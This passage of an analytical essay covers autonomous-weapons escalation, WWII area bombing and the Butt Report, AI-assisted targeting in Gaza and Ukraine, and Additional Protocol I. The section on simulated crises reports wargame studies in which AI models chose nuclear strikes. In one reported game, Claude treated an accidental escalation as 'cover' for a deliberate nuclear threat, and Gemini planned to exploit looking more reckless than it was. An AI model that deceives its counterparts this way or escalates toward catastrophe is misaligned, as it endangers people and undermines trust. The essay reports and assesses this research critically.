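Better safeguards may not be enough if autonomous weapons also meet more often, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each encounter between two sides' weapons has a 0.1 per cent chance of an accidental breach. The chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without one is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. The risk that builds up over more than three months at ten encounters a day would build up in a single day at 1,000. Making each encounter ten times safer would raise the chance of avoiding a breach over 1,000 encounters to about 90 per cent, but ten times as many encounters would bring it back down to about 37 per cent.

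The calculation assumes that errors are independent. But thousands of drones running the same program would share its faults, so their errors might come in clusters, and a cluster of errors looks more like a deliberate attack than an accident.

The harm from one mistaken attack depends on how the other side responds. Under strict tit-for-tat, each side copies the other's last move. Suppose side A attacks by mistake on Monday. B retaliates on Tuesday, while A, which suffered nothing on Monday, holds its fire. A then retaliates on Wednesday and B on Thursday, and the exchange never ends, although neither side wanted it. If each side instead has a one-in-three chance of letting any attack pass, the mistake leads on average to only two retaliatory attacks, and the chance of ten or more is below 2 per cent.

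A rule of forgiving attacks that may be accidents lets an enemy attack on purpose and call it a mistake. Germany followed something like this rule in May 1940, and the British raids continued.

### Speed

Two weeks passed between the stray bombs and the first great raid on London, and restraint collapsed despite that time to think. But Churchill and Hitler each had to give an order, and either could have held back, as Hitler had in May. If autonomous weapons return fire by a fixed rule, officials in effect decide to retaliate when they approve the rule, perhaps years before the attack and without knowing its circumstances.

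*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the fear of "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate before people can step in. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) explored the problem with a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study by the research organisation RAND. They concluded that machine decisions could lead to inadvertent escalation because they are fast, they differ from human understanding, and armed forces have little experience with them. They urged planners to assess how much each new system, and each new use of it, might escalate a conflict, and to play more scenarios. Their game is now mainly of historical interest because it came before the language models that armed forces are adopting.

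The danger of speed depends partly on the target. A ship's gun that shoots down an incoming missile has to react faster than a person can, and its target is the missile. The risk grows when a fast system may also strike the place the missile came from. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear stability depends mainly on whether each side could still retaliate after being attacked. A government confident that it could retaliate can wait to find out what happened. The article also predicts that people will defer less to machines as they gain experience with them.

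### Simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers against one another in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher on the escalation ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of accidents to GPT-5.2. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wide campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, so the accidents led to all-out war only because it had already escalated most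 of the way there.

Deliberate escalation was far more common. At least one side used battlefield (tactical) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, and opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in open-ended games against the other models and lost them all, but it won 75 per cent of games with a time limit by escalating sharply. Payne cautions that the scenarios also differed, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the deadlines.

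The rules may explain some of this aggression, because the side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory. Payne says 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Newer models have also replaced the three he tested.

In other experiments, models' answers depended heavily on how the question was put, and often varied even when it was repeated unchanged. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by experts. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in between 8 and 23 per cent of answers. But when the same model answered the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of prompts. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear strike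 in a board game against an opponent that could not hit back. In a game it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write out its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight AI models escalated more when the prompt stressed coercion and less when it stressed norms. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that models and human participants both escalated, choosing more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

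These results are a good reason not to rely on one model's advice in a crisis. They cannot be used to estimate how likely a real war is to escalate, because a change of wording can move the answer from never to nearly always. They also have little bearing on autonomous weapons, which mostly run narrower programs that recognise and follow targets. Touchent's game did not test fear of reprisal, because the opponent could not retaliate.

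### Could a state prove a malfunction?

A government whose drone attacked the wrong target would want the enemy to believe that the machine had failed. It might have better evidence than Germany had in 1940, such as a record of what the drone's sensors detected and what its program did. But showing the record could reveal how to defeat the weapon, and the enemy might suspect a forgery. A state that had attacked on purpose could also make the same excuse.

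A state's claim that an attack was an accident is more convincing if the state accepts a loss to support it. Hitler is said to have sent the crews who bombed London to the infantry. A state could ground every drone of the same type until it had found the fault. An enemy could observe this, and a state in the middle of a planned offensive would be reluctant to do it.

The side that had the accident may not want to explain it. In one of Payne's games, Claude reasoned that its accidental escalation "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the opponent did not know it was an accident. In another, Gemini planned to profit from looking more reckless than it was. Human leaders could reason the same way. At Anzio, the German officer accepted his opponent's word at some risk to his own troops, but neither army wanted a gas war.

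### Matching a rival's autonomy

A state can abandon restraint without retaliating for a forbidden attack, because it may also feel pressure to match what an enemy's weapons can do. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Ukraine and Russia have both turned to drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, and to software that keeps a drone on its target once the link is lost. Each adopted the software because it works under jamming, and would have had reason to adopt it even if the other had not. But once one side's drones get through more often, the other has a stronger reason to follow.

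Submarine warfare in the First World War shows how such pressure can weaken a rule. The law required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before sinking it. Britain armed its merchant ships and told their crews to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, so a German captain who surfaced to give the warning risked losing his boat. Similarly, an army that promised to keep a pilot in control of every drone would lose more drones by keeping that promise as the enemy's jamming improved.

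The pressure to act faster also affects commanders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme that uses AI to speed up commanders' decisions across all the armed services. One of the programme's five lines of work is to connect it with nuclear command and control. A rival that expects faster American decisions has a reason to speed up its own.

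### Hotlines and other confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation, without limiting weapons. Cold War examples include the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the agreements on incidents at sea. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They say states can use confidence-building measures in the meantime.

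In 1940, Britain and Germany had no agreed way to report a mistake or ask about one, which illustrates the case for a hotline. States could now agree in peacetime whom to call after a suspected malfunction, how soon, and what evidence to provide. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that armed autonomous systems could also follow shared rules for signalling that they are about to use more force. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have already made a related promise, saying in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

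A hotline is useless if autonomous weapons attack and retaliate before anyone can use it. It would therefore work best with a rule that these weapons may stop an incoming attack but need a person's order to strike back. An error would then lead to only one attack before a person had to decide whether to launch another. Armies would accept the delay more readily for strikes on cities or command posts than for drones at the front, where a few seconds can decide who survives. Neither measure would do much to reduce the pressure to match a rival, since a state that fully believes the enemy's explanation for an attack may still want the same weapons.

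## Inaccurate weapons, indiscriminate attack and the 1977 rules

A government that wanted to spare civilians in 1939 still needed crews who could hit their assigned targets. In August 1938, a year before the war, the head of Bomber Command, the RAF's bomber force, warned that some bombs aimed at German aircraft factories would miss and cause serious civilian casualties. Gray's *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*, a study in the RAF's own journal, describes the Air Ministry's reply. The ministry accepted that crews could not attack certain factories, even by day, without killing people nearby. It told the force to begin the war with targets it could identify and hit without spreading the damage.

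That policy did not last. German defences shot down so many bombers in daylight that the RAF turned mainly to night raids. In July 1940 Charles Portal, then head of Bomber Command, complained that average crews flying by moonlight could be sure of finding only three of the ten main aircraft-industry targets on his list. He also objected that most of the targets were in thinly populated country, where the many bombs that missed would hit nothing else of importance. Inaccuracy thus gave commanders a reason to prefer targets among factories and houses, where stray bombs would do more damage and put more civilians at risk.

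### The Butt Report

In the summer of 1941 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had a civil servant named Butt check night bomber crews' reports against more than 600 photographs taken from their aircraft in June and July. Butt's August report counted how many of the crews who claimed to have attacked a target had come within five miles of it.

| Attacks claimed by crews | Share within five miles |
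|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, no moon | 1 in 15 |

Five miles was a generous test, since a circle of that radius covers about 78 square miles. The figures also leave out the third of crews who did not claim to have attacked. With them included, only about 22 per cent of the bombers sent out came within five miles of their targets.

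Senior officers objected that the weather had been unusually bad and that the photographs covered only a tenth of the flights. One suggested that squadrons gave cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who later led Bomber Command, thought the cameras went to the best crews, which would mean the true results were even worse. Cherwell told Churchill that, however inaccurate the figures might be, they were striking enough that action was needed.

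### How area bombing became policy

On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. This was area bombing, bombing a whole built-up district instead of particular military targets within it. Portal, now head of the RAF, wrote the next day that crews were to aim at the built-up areas, not at the dockyards or aircraft factories mentioned in the directive. Harris, whom people often credit with the policy, took command a week later.

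There is a good case that inaccuracy caused this. Britain had no army on the Continent and few other ways to attack Germany. It lost too many aircraft in daylight raids, and at night a city was the smallest target most crews could find. Gray describes a gradual shift in which legality, morality and technical ability were hard to separate, and considers the result inevitable. He notes that the prohibition on indiscriminate bombing formally stood until 1942, and that Bomber Command had reminded its crews of it.

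The order of events suggests that inaccuracy was not the only reason for area bombing. In September 1940, eleven months before Butt reported, Portal proposed answering each indiscriminate raid on a British town with an indiscriminate raid on a German one. He wrote that the whole of Essen could "for practical purposes be regarded as a military objective". The Air Ministry resisted, but its directive at the end of October called for heavy destruction in large towns. In July 1941 another directive named civilian morale and transport as Germany's weakest points. Crews were to attack railway targets on moonlit nights and whole towns on other nights. The planners had chosen the railway targets partly because they lay close to industrial districts. When Butt's figures discredited the moonlight attacks a few weeks later, the plan already included area bombing.

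The planners then allowed for this inaccuracy in their calculations. They took as their standard the German raid on Coventry, which had dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. Bombing 43 German towns with 15 million people at that rate every month would take 18,750 tons a month. They assumed that only a quarter of the aircraft sent would attack the target, so the bombers had to set out with 75,000 tons, which required 4,000 heavy bombers. Churchill doubted that bombing could decide the war, but he kept the plan to build the largest possible force.

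Britain could also have drawn the opposite conclusion. Under the unadopted Hague draft of 1923, a crew that could not hit its target without bombing civilians indiscriminately had to refrain from bombing. The aircraft could also have been used elsewhere. According to *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of a Government of Canada official history, the scientists Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett wanted Bomber Command to do more against German submarines. Studies of the raids on Hull and Birmingham had found no panic and production losses of no more than 5 per cent. Portal and Harris took comfort instead from reports that bombing could put German morale under severe strain.

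Inaccuracy therefore explains why the RAF gave up on factories, but not why it attacked towns instead of sending more bombers to sea. That choice rested on a belief about morale and the wish to strike at Germany directly, though crews' limitations made it easier to justify. Better equipment did not reverse the choice. The ministry expected Gee, a radio navigation aid just coming into service, to help crews concentrate their bombs on industrial towns.

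The RAF's bombing of Lübeck in March 1942 shows how much its choice of targets had come to depend on what it could hit. The port was easy to find, poorly defended and full of old timbered houses. More than 90 per cent of the buildings that the raid destroyed or badly damaged were homes.

### Precise weapons and mistaken targets

Butt had found that the crews who missed were mostly lost, and that many of them believed they were in the right place. Their mistake was partly like that of an AI-guided weapon that precisely hits something it has wrongly identified, although people often contrast the two. After a raid on Mannheim in May 1942, crews reported that they had recognised the town and its river, but photographs showed that almost all of them had bombed forest fires, and possibly decoys.

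Precision changes the consequences of choosing the wrong target. About half of Bomber Command's bombs between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country, whereas a guided weapon sent to the wrong house destroys it.

An AI system's errors are also harder to foresee than a bomber crew's. Crews were known to do worse on dark nights and over distant targets, but an AI system may fail because of a change that a person would think irrelevant. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how recognition software can deteriorate quickly outside the conditions it learned from. A model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Even a system trained on many landscapes can do badly if its developers tested and adjusted it in only one of them. Users may not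 notice the errors, because they cannot follow how the system reaches its answers and tend to trust it too much.

Older automatic weapons are easier to predict. The Hoover Institution (2025) lists the Patriot air-defence system and a close-defence naval gun among weapons that can already engage targets without further human action. These weapons target a narrow class of objects, such as incoming missiles. Even so, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

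A targeting tool can lower the error rate and still increase the number of wrong targets, because it proposes so many more. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool proposes 100 targets a day and 95 per cent of them are correct. Five a day are still wrong, or about 150 a month. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each proposal finishes the day's list in 33 minutes and has little chance of finding the five. Without the tool, an army might find only ten targets a day and get one wrong, which is twice the error rate but a fifth as many errors.

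A tool described as "95 per cent accurate" can also produce a list of targets made up mostly of civilians. Suppose the tool examines 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters, and classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It flags 95 of the fighters, but also 5 per cent of the 9,900 civilians, or 495 people, so about 84 per cent of the people on its list are civilians. A commander needs to know what share of the proposed targets will be wrong in the place where the army will use the tool.

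### Evidence from Gaza and Ukraine

Most of the evidence from Gaza concerns AI-assisted targeting. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. That figure does not show how many of them were killed, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

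SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged that much of Israel's bombing and shelling of Gaza in 2023 appeared indiscriminate or disproportionate. In August 2025 +972 and the Guardian reported that an Israeli military database listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead by May, when the health ministry in Gaza counted about 53,000 deaths in all. The army disputed the figures. They suggest that a very high share of the dead were civilians, but they do not show how many died because software had picked the wrong person. Israeli officers told +972 that the army at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior militant, and identifying the militant correctly would not have prevented those deaths.

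In Ukraine the software is more often in the weapon itself. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' list of systems already in use includes the Ukrainian Saker Scout and the Russian Lancet, a drone that can reportedly select the target it crashes into. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* attributes daily battlefield casualties to autonomous weapons. But there is no reliable count of attacks in which the software chose the target rather than following one a pilot had chosen before losing the link to the drone.

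The strongest evidence of drones killing civilians in Ukraine concerns drones flown by human pilots. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian operators had deliberately attacked civilians in Kherson province. The operators could see the civilians on live video and used precise weapons to murder them.

### When AI could reduce civilian harm

An army that wants to spare civilians could gain from AI. Software can check a proposed target against a list of hospitals and schools, or detect a family entering a building after an officer has approved an attack. A weapon that lands within a metre of its target can carry a smaller warhead than one that lands within fifty metres. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine, unlike a frightened soldier, need not shoot first to protect itself.

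These benefits depend on how the army uses the system. It must test the system in conditions like those of the war, keep testing it as the enemy adapts, give officers the time and independent information they need to reject a proposal, and be willing to cancel attacks. If the army uses the time it saves to attack ten times as many targets, total harm may rise even though each attack is more accurate.

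### What Additional Protocol I requires

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty added to the Geneva Conventions, addresses most of the failures of the bombing war. It starts from distinction, the duty to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects and to attack only military targets.

| Article | Rule | Wartime problem |
|---|---|---|
| 48 and 52 | Attack only military targets, meaning for objects those that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage | The pledges of 1939 lacked a shared definition of a military target |
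| 51(4) | No attack that is not, or cannot be, directed at a specific military target, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires | Crews bombed at night without finding their targets |
| 51(5)(a) | No bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as one | Area bombing |
| 51(5)(b) | No attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected | Factories and railway yards stood among houses |
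| 57 | Do everything feasible to verify the target, limit civilian harm, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Crews relied on guesses about where they were |
| 51(6) | No reprisals against civilians | Each side answered raids on its own towns |
| 36 | Review the legality of new weapons | Air forces built up bomber fleets before they knew how accurate these would be |

A raid on Berlin in August 1943 shows how Article 51(5)(a) works. According to the Government of Canada, only five of the 468 bombing photographs that analysts could place showed positions within three miles of the aiming point. The bombs destroyed 13 industrial works, 2,115 houses and the barracks of Hitler's SS bodyguard, and also hit an officers' school and Tempelhof airfield. Several of these were military targets, but they lay far apart in a city full of civilians. If the Protocol had been in force, a plan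 to bomb the districts around them as one target would have been illegal, even if every bomb had landed where the planners wanted. The rule also rules out Portal's argument about Essen.

Drones released over a district are a harder case. Suppose a commander sends 50 drones into a neighbourhood that contains eight enemy positions. If each drone may attack only one of those positions, the commander has treated them separately. If the drones may attack anything their software classifies as military, the neighbourhood is only the area they search, and each explosion may be small and precise. A lawyer could then argue that nobody has treated the district as a single target, so Article 51(5)(a), whose drafters had in mind bombs that spread across a town, may not settle the matter alone. The attack may still be indiscriminate under Article 51(4) if the commander does not know what the drones will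 hit and the software cannot reliably tell a fighter's lorry from a baker's.

Article 57 raises a further difficulty if the drones lose contact, because the commander can no longer call them back. It also applies to the use of the tool that makes five mistakes a day. The law does not treat every honest mistake as a violation, but a commander who knows that one proposal in twenty is wrong, and approves each in 20 seconds, can hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify them. The limit on excessive harm applies to each attack separately, so an army that makes many more attacks can kill many more civilians without exceeding the limit in any of them.

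A review under Article 36 could find such problems before a war. However, Pump Court Chambers' *The lawyer belongs at the design table, not the final gate* points out that the duty falls on states, not on the companies that design the weapons, and that a finished product is expensive to change. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that the legal interpretations and value judgments developers build into software and its displays in peacetime can later lead soldiers into violations. He finds that present law largely neglects this stage. A review also misses later changes to the software, unless the state reviews each important update.

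### The long delay and the states outside

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 had left bombing largely unregulated. The fourth protects civilians mainly when they are in enemy hands, under occupation or in internment. It forbids attacks on civilian hospitals and allows states to agree on safe zones, but contains no general rule on bombing towns. Such a rule would have restricted the bombers that Britain and the United States had just used in the war, and atomic weapons gave them another reason to avoid one. The Nuremberg tribunal had not convicted anyone for the Blitz. When the Red Cross proposed detailed rules in 1956, governments did not adopt them, partly because they would have limited nuclear weapons.

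More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. Many of its rules, including distinction and the ban on indiscriminate attacks, still bind these states as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states. The United States does not accept that the ban on reprisals is customary law.

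Some members also qualified that ban. When Britain ratified in 1998, it accepted the rules protecting civilians on the basis that its enemy would "scrupulously observe" them too, almost the words of Roosevelt's appeal in 1939. If an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain claimed a right to take otherwise prohibited measures to make it stop. This exception is narrower than Britain's in 1939. The enemy must first have ignored a formal warning, and the decision must be made at the highest level of government. A stray bomb would not meet the test, and a reprisal on the following night would be hard to justify. But the old weakness remains, because the government that wants to retaliate also decides whether the enemy acted deliberately.

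### Can failed rules be useful later?

Delegates to the talks on autonomous weapons have often spoken as if states can set limits only before armies use the weapons. Brazil, quoted in a 2019 post for the ICRC, referred to a "narrow historical window of opportunity". In a 2025 article in *International Affairs*, the international relations scholars Sarah Percy and Neil Renic studied three attempts to regulate a weapon before its widespread use: the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, and the rules on bombing from 1899 onwards.

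Percy and Renic accept that it is hard to regulate a weapon early, because nobody knows how it will develop and there are no victims yet whose suffering could shock governments into agreement. Campaigners therefore appeal to the horror of an older weapon, as the Red Cross did when it compared blinding lasers to the gas of 1918. Percy and Renic reply to sceptics that lawmakers build on earlier law, including law that failed. One should judge an early rule both by whether it controlled the weapon and by how later negotiators used it. The ban on exploding bullets, for example, did not cover bullets that expand in the body, but it gave other states an argument against Britain's use of them, and Britain conceded in 1907.

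Percy and Renic trace limits on bombing from the balloon ban through the 1923 draft to the pledges of 1939. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated the 1923 rules as customary law when it considered the atomic bombings. The wording of the 1977 Protocol also supports the claim of continuity. It keeps versions of the draft's bans on terror bombing and indiscriminate attack, and its phrase "definite military advantage" is close to the draft's "distinct military advantage". The negotiators of 1977 improved on the draft by dropping its looser standard for towns near the front.

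A resemblance in wording does not prove that the early failures made the later treaty more likely. Thirty-two years passed between the end of the war and the Protocol, although the draft was available throughout. During that time, newly independent states gained a say in the negotiations, and the American bombing of Vietnam revived public anger. Precision weapons also made restraint less of a military disadvantage. In 1972, American aircraft used laser-guided bombs to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which had survived years of attacks. But precision cannot be the whole explanation, since most air forces still had few guided bombs in 1977. The early drafts probably influenced the treaty's wording much more than governments' desire for a treaty.

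Percy and Renic's argument is also hard to refute, because they do not promise that early rules will eventually succeed, and almost any failure could still prove useful later. A stricter test would compare weapons whose early rules failed with similar weapons that had no early rules, to see whether states regulated the first group sooner.

Civilians still die under bombardment. Boillot (2025), in *Ending the Normalisation of Civilian Harm from Explosive Weapons*, attributes much of a recent sharp rise in civilian harm to warring parties' complete disregard for their legal obligations. Kuwali (2026), in *Why Africa should act now on explosive weapons in populated areas*, says the harm from using these weapons in towns is often predictable. The Protocol gives investigators a standard for judging attacks, which the victims of 1940 lacked, but this achieves less than preventing the attacks would.

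The same doubts apply to autonomous weapons. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* points to American plans in 2026 to speed up the military's adoption of AI. A post at the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, concedes that the UN experts' final report mostly restates existing law, but defends its value. Later negotiators will need definite rules to reuse if that report is to serve as the 1923 draft did. The draft specified when a crew had to refrain from bombing. The phrase "control and human judgment" gives a commander much less guidance than the Red Cross's proposal to confine autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature. Governments have not accepted that proposal, but they could later adopt it almost word for word.
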